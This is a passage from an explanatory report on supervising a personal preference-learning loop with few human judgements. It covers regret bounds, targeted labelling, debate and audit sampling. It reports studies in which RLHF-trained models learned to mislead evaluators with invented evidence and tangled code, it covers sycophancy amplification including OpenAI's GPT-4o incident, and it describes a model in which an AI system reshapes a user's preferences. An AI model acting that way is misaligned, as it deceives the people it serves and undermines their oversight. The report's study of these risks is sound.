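The formula depends on the total number of human judgements, not their share of all comparisons, so twenty answers give the same figure whether the judge decides 10,000 comparisons or ten million. This is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that an owner can supervise a great many automated comparisons with a few judgements. But the number of extra mistakes still grows with the number of comparisons. An average regret of 0.03 means 300 extra mistakes in 10,000 comparisons and 300,000 in ten million.

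The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* explains why no method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose one of two opposite rules is right 55.6% of the time and the other 44.4%. After 20 answers, any method will choose the worse rule at least 28% of the time, whichever comparisons it asks about. If the gap between the rules' accuracies is halved, telling them apart takes about four times as many answers.

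The constants in a regret bound matter when the owner can answer only a few questions. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a bound with explicit constants for a learner whose questions reveal the best choice before it acts. With 1,000 rules and 7,300 questions in a year, average regret is at most 0.09. The theorem does not cover the first day, because it requires more than 200 questions for 10,000 comparisons.

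A learner needs fewer answers on easier problems, such as when one rule is strictly better than the rest. In that case, according to *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), a learner that adapts its questioning needs a number of answers roughly proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. For a year's 3.65 million comparisons, that is about 1,900 answers, or five a day, again leaving out constants. In a simulation with 225 rules and 50,000 rounds, the method's regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that received every answer.

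### What the bounds say about 99% autonomy

A loop can reach Gwern's figure of 99% autonomy by asking its owner few questions, however bad its other decisions are, so the evidence that those decisions are good has to come from the bounds. By the formula above, reducing average regret to 1% would take about 69,000 answers, or nine and a half years at 20 a day.

Gwern hopes that well-chosen questions will reduce error exponentially fast, and sometimes they can. Suppose an owner's ideal email length is between 0 and 1,000 words. The owner's choice between versions of 490 and 510 words would show whether the ideal is above or below 500 words. Ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, would narrow it to about one word. Twenty questions at random lengths would leave a range of about 90 words on average.

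But each answer has to be right, since a mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer has a 75% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 6%. The later questions are also the hardest, because the owner has to choose between emails that differ by only a few words. Repeating questions can correct some mistakes, but it cancels much of the reduction in the number of questions.

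The bounds also compare the learner with one fixed rule, but an owner's wishes may change. *Prediction Learning and Games* notes that a learner can instead be compared with sequences of rules. This weakens the bound, because there are far more sequences than rules. If the best of the 1,000 rules can change once in a year, at the start of any day, the bound on average regret after 7,300 answers rises from 0.03 to about 0.05. If the best rule can change every month, the bound is about 0.11.

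A learner with low regret can still disagree with the owner often if the best candidate rule does. If the best rule disagrees with the owner on 15% of comparisons, a learner with an average regret of 0.03 disagrees on 18%. A comment in the source file of Gwern's essay quotes the AI model Claude making the same point about DAgger's successors and related methods: "They bound regret, not absolute quality". These methods guarantee only the best result that this kind of model can achieve, which may not be a good imitation of the owner.

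Gwern's plan also differs from the methods the theorems cover. In DAgger, the expert corrects everything, and the basic method of label-efficient prediction selects comparisons for judgement at random. Gwern's plan selects those the model is unsure about, so it needs accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. If the model is confidently wrong about a comparison, the owner will not be shown it and cannot correct the error.

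Finally, average regret doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. The owner needs a rule that requires approval for irreversible decisions, however confident the model is.

### Measured savings from targeted questions

Experiments have found large savings, although most had no new human judgements. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested targeted labelling on two public collections of comparisons, one of 161,000 about helpful and harmless answers (HH-RLHF) and one of 93,000 about summaries (TL;DR). GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and a reward model then trained on those labels. The method used the places where the reward model and its own training labels fitted badly:

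1. A program ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label.
2. It kept the labels with which the reward model strongly agreed.
3. It reversed the labels with which the reward model most strongly disagreed, without asking anyone.
4. It took human labels for the next most doubtful pairs, and put four copies of each into the training data.
5. A new reward model trained on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI ones, and the process repeated.

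Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels for 7% of TL;DR raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. For comparison, Xu and colleagues replaced a random sample of GPT-4o's labels with human ones. With 6% of the data labelled by humans, each targeted label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

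The choice of pairs explains only part of that advantage. In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the targeted human labels but neither copied them nor filtered out doubtful AI labels:

| Version, after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted labels, no copying or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The targeted labels had almost no effect on their own, because the many AI labels outweighed them. An owner who adds 20 careful answers to 9,980 automated ones should therefore give the human answers extra weight. The random baseline, as described, did not copy or filter labels, so the comparison was unequal.

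The "human" labels were also unusually predictable. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth in every experiment. They did this because both datasets contain many labelling errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the policies trained on the altered labels. But the reversals must also have removed some real preferences that are hard for a reward model to learn, as a single owner's unusual tastes are.

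Cutting human judgements by 94% can still leave a lot of work. Six per cent of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 comparisons, which would take 16 months at 20 a day.

Jia's experiments used even fewer comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. In each of 300 rounds, the policy and the question-writing policy together produced 32 pairs. After 100 rounds, or 3,200 comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 52.7% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. The best rival method that collected new comparisons during training reached 50.8% after 300 rounds. With a Qwen2 model, the figures were 69.0% and 67.6%.

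Here too, choosing the questions was only part of the method. Jia also trained the policy cautiously, against the least favourable reward model that still fitted the comparisons. Removing this caution hurt results more than removing the question-writing policy. Jia also proves a regret bound, but it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of features.

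*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, tests the choice of questions more directly. Its best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible reward models at random and takes the answer each one scores highest. If the two answers differ, they form the next question. The questions therefore compare answers that might be the best, and few involve two bad answers. The researchers represented the range of plausible reward models with an epistemic neural network, whose scores vary with an extra random input where the data leave them uncertain.

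Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer questions than passive collection to reach the same performance. A reward model simulated the human raters, so the result shows how much choosing good questions can help when the answers follow a stable pattern.

### Asking a person to settle one disputed step

Debate reduces a person's work by having one model look for mistakes in another's reasoning. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras analysed a version called doubly-efficient debate. One model carries out a long task and writes down every step, including its prediction of the person's judgement wherever the task needs one. A second model looks for a mistake and challenges a single step. The person judges that step, and their answer decides which model wins.

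For example, a plan might rest on 10,000 predicted human judgements. If the second model challenges number 6,214, the person has to judge only that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, when human answers are consistent, a fixed number of human judgements is enough for a task of any length. The honest model needs only moderately more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent uses far more. In earlier theory, the honest model's computation could grow exponentially.

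The proof assumes that the task can be written as explicit steps and that any wrong conclusion rests on at least one wrong step that a person can recognise. The second model must be able to find that step and have a reason to reveal it, which it would lack if the two models colluded. If human answers vary at random, the conclusion must also not change too much when the probability of each answer changes slightly. More sensitive conclusions require more human judgements.

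Debate suits a business plan or a legal argument better than a preference loop. The 10,000 comparisons in a day are mostly separate questions of taste, so a mistake in one does not produce a contradiction in another. Two models could still debate which output the owner would choose, citing the owner's past choices, and the owner would judge only the unresolved cases. But if neither model has learned that the owner dislikes bullet points, that objection will not come up in the debate.

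### Why some questions should stay random

All targeted questioning has the same weakness. If the owner reviews only the comparisons the judge is unsure about, the owner cannot catch the mistakes the judge makes with confidence. Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because they often make the same mistakes.

Suppose the judge is unsure about 2,000 of the day's 10,000 comparisons and gets 30% of them wrong, or 600. It is confident about the other 8,000 and gets 5% of them wrong, or 400. The table compares three ways to choose 20 comparisons for the owner to judge, each drawn at random within the groups named.

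| Comparisons the owner judges | Mistakes found per day | Chance of finding a confident mistake that day | Standard error of the overall error rate after eight days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 uncertain | 6.0 | 0% | No valid estimate |
| 20 from all comparisons | 2.0 | 56% | 2.4 points |
| 15 uncertain and 5 confident | 4.8 | 23% | 2.9 points |

Asking only about uncertain comparisons finds three times as many mistakes as asking at random, but it finds none of the 400 confident mistakes. The mixed plan finds more than twice as many mistakes as asking at random, and over eight days it has an 87% chance of finding at least one confident mistake. The mixed plan can also serve as an audit if the program weights each group by its share of all comparisons. Without that weighting, the owner would estimate the judge's error rate at about 24% instead of the actual 10%.

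Xu and colleagues included a small check of this kind. Before relying on the labels on which GPT-4o and the reward model agreed, they collected human labels for a sample of them, less than 0.1% of the data. A sample that size is enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding of what the user wants, but it could easily miss a preference that affects only a few per cent of comparisons.

Confident mistakes matter more in a self-play loop than in ordinary labelling. If the judge confidently overrates bullet points, the policy will write more of them, and the judge's uncertainty will be too low for those comparisons to be referred to the owner. The owner should draw some of the random checks from the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on the next policy.

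## When the owner's judgements are themselves a poor guide

So far this report has treated the owner's choices as correct apart from random slips. But an owner can also make the same mistake repeatedly, fall for a persuasive answer, change their mind, or click through the day's questions without reading them. Refreshes and audits will not reveal any of this, because both use the owner's judgement as the standard.

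### When the comparisons are wrong

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested training with unreliable supervisors. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for a fallible person. It wrote example answers for a larger model to learn from, and a second version of it then compared the larger model's outputs. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The researchers scored the mathematics and database tasks against correct answers and used GPT-4o to score the instruction-following task.

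Learning from flawed examples worked fairly well. The larger model did better than the small one that had written them, though much worse than when it learned from correct examples. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It added little or nothing and sometimes did harm, though it should have narrowed the gap. With a weak KL penalty, the policy overoptimised the mistaken comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this, but also prevented the large changes needed to unlearn errors in the examples. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons came from a program that always chose the better answer.

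Ye and colleagues got more from the same kind of comparisons by using them to correct the examples:

1. A program split the example answers into two halves and trained a model on each.
2. Each model wrote new answers to the prompts in the other half.
3. The supervisor compared each new answer with the existing one.
4. The program replaced up to 15% of the examples, starting with the replacements the supervisor was most confident about.
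5. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the corrected set, and the process repeated.

This beat DPO in all four tests, but by less than ten percentage points. Replacing examples without using any comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable supervision helped. A mistaken comparison leaves one bad example in a large set, and a later round can replace it.

The researchers repeated the test with people working under time limits. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped natural forest. After a comparison, a model's correct explanation replaced this answer. Over two rounds, correcting the examples improved performance steadily, while DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly and then levelled off.

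An owner who doubts their comparisons could use them to improve the anchor data, but each round of the human study used 1,000 comparisons, which would take 50 days to collect at 20 a day. The method also cannot remove a mistake the owner always makes, because the corrected examples will contain it too.

### Measuring the owner's consistency

To find out how noisy the owner's choices are, a program can repeat some pairs after a few days, with the order reversed and the earlier choice hidden. If each choice matches the owner's real preference with probability q, and mistakes are independent, two choices on the same pair agree with probability

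q² + (1 − q)²

An owner who makes the same choice on 80% of repeated pairs has a q of about 89%. If they do so on only 62.5%, q is 75%, and each choice carries less than a fifth of a bit of information. Estimating the rate of agreement from twenty repeated pairs gives a standard error of about nine percentage points.

How consistently people judge responses depends on the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that when people rated pairs of responses again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between personalised answers after three days. When they had marked one answer as only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the clear preferences.

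Owners sometimes have no preference between two responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people may have no real opinion about greetings or routine facts. An owner should be able to answer "no preference", and the loop should not train on those pairs.

Asking someone the same question again cannot reveal a mistake they make every time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that a language model repeated its judgements of research papers more reliably than people repeated theirs, but warns that this does not make the model more accurate.

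### Outputs that mislead the evaluator

Training can also make mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to check the outputs, without telling them whether each output was produced before or after training. The readers had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see the passage and the model's argument. The students had ten minutes and could run tests.

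Training barely improved correctness, but people approved of the outputs more often:

| Task and judge used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judge trained on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, judge trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
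| Programming, two simple tests as the judge | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer than before, so neither group had become careless. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people ran.

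An audit based on the owner's judgements would show progress if training only made the owner accept more wrong outputs. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct both before and after training, and the owner accepts 70% of the correct ones each time. If they accept 41% of the wrong ones before training and 65% afterwards, approval rises from about 56% to 68%, although the outputs are no better. A larger random sample would measure the approval rate more precisely but would not correct this error.

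Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to bugs. In the reading task, the judge never saw the passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. The policy usually saw too little of the passage to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three experiments and used a newer model, accuracy rose to about 70% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the judge's information to imitate people with no time to check a long text.

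Given the critique, the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens in well-built training. But a judge in a preference loop often sees only a request and two answers, without the documents needed to check them. An owner whose loop works this way has the same flaw and good reason to worry about it.

### What quick approval rewards

Flattery can win approval even when the answer contains no factual errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring outputs.

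Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* measures how much people reward sycophancy. In data up to June 2026, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose between them. Across all models, more sycophantic answers won noticeably more often, but more than half of that effect arose because some weak models were also sycophantic. With the models' overall strength held constant, an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had odds of winning of 1.12 to 1, or about 53%. Achieving the user's goal better by the same margin helped more, with odds of 1.28 to 1, or about 56%. Language models supplied the sycophancy scores, so these figures are approximate.

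A self-play loop can amplify a slight preference for flattery. Suppose flattering answers beat plain ones 53% of the time, and the two kinds start out equally common and differ in nothing else. Under the update rule Wu and colleagues use, with η = 1, flattering answers would make up about 80% of the total after 50 rounds and 94% after 100.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal,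 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release. OpenAI wasn't running a self-play loop, and it pooled ratings from many users. But a single owner's quick clicks could reward the same behaviour, with no other tester to object. An owner who feels uneasy about the outputs should be willing to stop the loop even if the win rate is rising.

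The best way to counter persuasion is to collect judgements later, when the consequences are known. *RLHS* (2025) proposes this for chatbots that advise on purchases. The method simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, such as whether the product meets their needs, and then asks for feedback. A chatbot gains less by raising false hopes if users rate it after seeing how the purchase turned out.

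Waiting for real consequences conflicts with frequent refreshes. If advice takes a month to prove good or bad, a policy moving at 0.5 nats a day will by then be 15 nats from the policy that gave it. Simulating the consequences is faster, but a simulation is another automated system whose errors the policy may exploit. An owner could judge most outputs immediately and judge a few of them again a month later, to measure how often the verdict changes once the consequences are known.

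### Learning what one wants

An owner may also discover what they want by looking at outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine professionals who build software with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to design checks for a system that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. They gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a tool chose the automated checks that best matched their ratings.

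The participants' standards changed as they judged outputs, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants noticed new kinds of bad output and wanted to add criteria. Others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

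The study was small, and no participant spent months teaching a system their own tastes. Still, it suggests that an owner's first few hundred judgements may reflect standards they no longer hold. Wolf and colleagues found that a judge should train on comparisons from every round, but their simulated rater's preferences never changed. An owner should be able to revise old choices, and a program could prompt them by repeating early pairs where their choice conflicts with recent ones. One participant said that everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which would take the owner a day.

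### When the loop changes the owner

It is a different matter if the loop has altered what the owner wants. After months of reading bulleted memos, an owner may come to prefer them simply through habit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function depends on a mental state θ, which the AI system's actions can change. Two natural goals for the system are to maximise

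real-time reward = sum over t of R(θₜ, actionₜ)

initial reward = sum over t of R(θ₀, actionₜ)

The first scores each action by what the person wants at the time, and the second by what they wanted at the start.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100, but it makes Bob a believer, so each later one scores 100. The real-time total is positive by the third step, so the policy that maximizes it converts Bob. The initial-reward goal avoids this, but it can discourage changes that would be good for the user. A therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a user who currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking may keep encouraging them and make them harder to outgrow.

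A judge trained only on the owner's newest choices adopts any change in their tastes, including changes the loop itself caused, while a judge trained only once keeps applying their original tastes even after those change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible definitions of alignment for changing preferences. All of them either permitted undesirable influence or were so cautious that doing nothing was often the best action. They also show that harmful and welcome influence can have the same mathematical description, so a program cannot always distinguish the two from the mathematics alone.

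Self-play training normally rewards each answer separately, so the policy has little direct incentive to change what the owner will want next month. But Wei and colleagues modelled a selector with changing tastes and showed that preferences that move towards whatever the policy produces can be enough to make a loop drift from where it began.

An owner can check whether their tastes have changed by setting aside 40 pairs of texts from outside the loop and judging them again every few months. Someone who normally repeats 80% of their choices would reverse about eight, so sixteen reversals would very probably mean that their tastes had changed. The owner could then write down why. "My clients kept missing the deadline in long emails" is a reason learned from experience, whereas having no reason suggests habit. A break from the loop's outputs may also help, since Bob's original views return when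 the system no longer influences him, though real people may not recover so easily.

### Other people's taste

An owner who judges few comparisons has to rely on a judge that has learned mostly from other people's judgements. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI judges predict preferences between short stories. The stories came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and the preferred story in each pair was the one with clearly more upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was the best off-the-shelf judge and agreed with the votes on 73% of 2,480 pairs. Judges trained on about 44,000 other pairs from the same forum reached 78%.

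The trained judge did less well with new stories and different readers. It ranked 64 model-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 British and American crowdworkers then compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. A self-play loop involves the same change of material, because it applies its judge to a model's new outputs.

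Prolific found a similar limit in ordinary conversations. Its best predictors correctly guessed which of two models a person would choose about 66% of the time, and different methods gave almost the same result. Giving a language-model judge the person's earlier reasoning changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) adjusted an earlier round of this data to match the census, which is sensible for learning what a population prefers but does not help with one owner's preferences.

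These percentages could rise. Newer models have since outperformed the judges LitBench tested, and Prolific doesn't know how much of the remaining 34% is inconsistency, because it has not yet asked people to repeat their choices. Only 2,386 participants made five or more comparisons, so the data are limited evidence about an owner who makes 20 a day.

A judge that agreed with an owner's choices no more often than this would add little to an audit. Under the earlier accuracy table's assumptions, a judge with 73% accuracy makes 200 human judgements as useful as 254, and one with 66% accuracy makes them as useful as 223. Before relying on a published score, an owner should therefore measure how often a judge agrees with their choices, and compare that with how often they make the same choice when asked again.

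### Fatigue and rubber-stamping

The owner's task becomes duller as the judge improves. If the judge has a 10% error rate, the owner's random sample turns up about two mistakes a day, but at 1% it turns up one every five days. Owners who read carefully will nearly always agree with the judge, so they get little reward for the effort and are strongly tempted to approve everything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists fatigue as one reason human judgements vary, but doesn't measure it.

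High agreement can hide a failure to catch faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to check sentence pairs from a grammar test, of which only 5.5% were faulty. The models agreed with the human majority about 94–95% of the time but found only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, whereas a single person found 47%. A tired human owner who approves everything would show the same pattern.

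Rubber-stamping also corrupts the audit by making the judge look perfect. If the judge has a 10% error rate, an owner who reads every pair has only a 1.5% chance of agreeing with it 40 times in a row, so two days of unbroken agreement should raise suspicion. Hiding the judge's choice removes the easiest way to approve without reading. The program can also occasionally include a pair with a known answer or two identical outputs.

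Asking fewer, harder questions may hold the owner's attention better. The participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* generally liked grading, but several wanted to concentrate on criteria that needed their judgement and leave things like word counts to a program. Some stopped after ten outputs, while others continued for ten minutes. These findings support the idea, but no participant had to keep grading for months.

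Harder questions are often close calls, so the owner's answers will be less consistent. These questions also cannot replace the random sample, which has to include easy cases. With 20 minutes a day, an owner could spend three minutes on each of five difficult comparisons and one minute on each of five random ones. But the audit would then have five random judgements a day instead of 20, which doubles its standard error.

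### Reasons and edits

With a few minutes for each output, the owner can also write down why one answer is better, which helps to clarify their criteria. In the same study, participants who graded outputs first and explained what was wrong with the bad ones found rules they had not thought of before.

Reasons are less reliable as data for predicting choices. Prolific had a language model explain choices it was shown, turned the explanations into features, and rescored those features without revealing the winner. This made predictions 1.4 points worse. People can also invent plausible reasons after the fact, so the owner should test a rule drawn from their comments on new choices before the judge applies it to thousands of comparisons.

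An edit shows what the owner wants more specifically than a choice between two answers. In the earlier example, the owner chose an answer that was both briefer and blunter, and the judge learned to favour both qualities. If the owner had instead shortened the other answer without changing its tone, the two versions would have differed only in brevity, and the judge would not have mistakenly learned to favour bluntness. Edits can also restore kinds of answer that the policy no longer writes and the owner therefore cannot choose. The edited answers can then serve as anchor data.

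Edits also have limits. The owner starts from the policy's draft, so they may polish an essay that needed a different argument. Fein and colleagues consider expert edits well suited to improving style but not to judging whole stories. At five minutes each, four edits would take all of the owner's 20 minutes, leaving no time for an audit.
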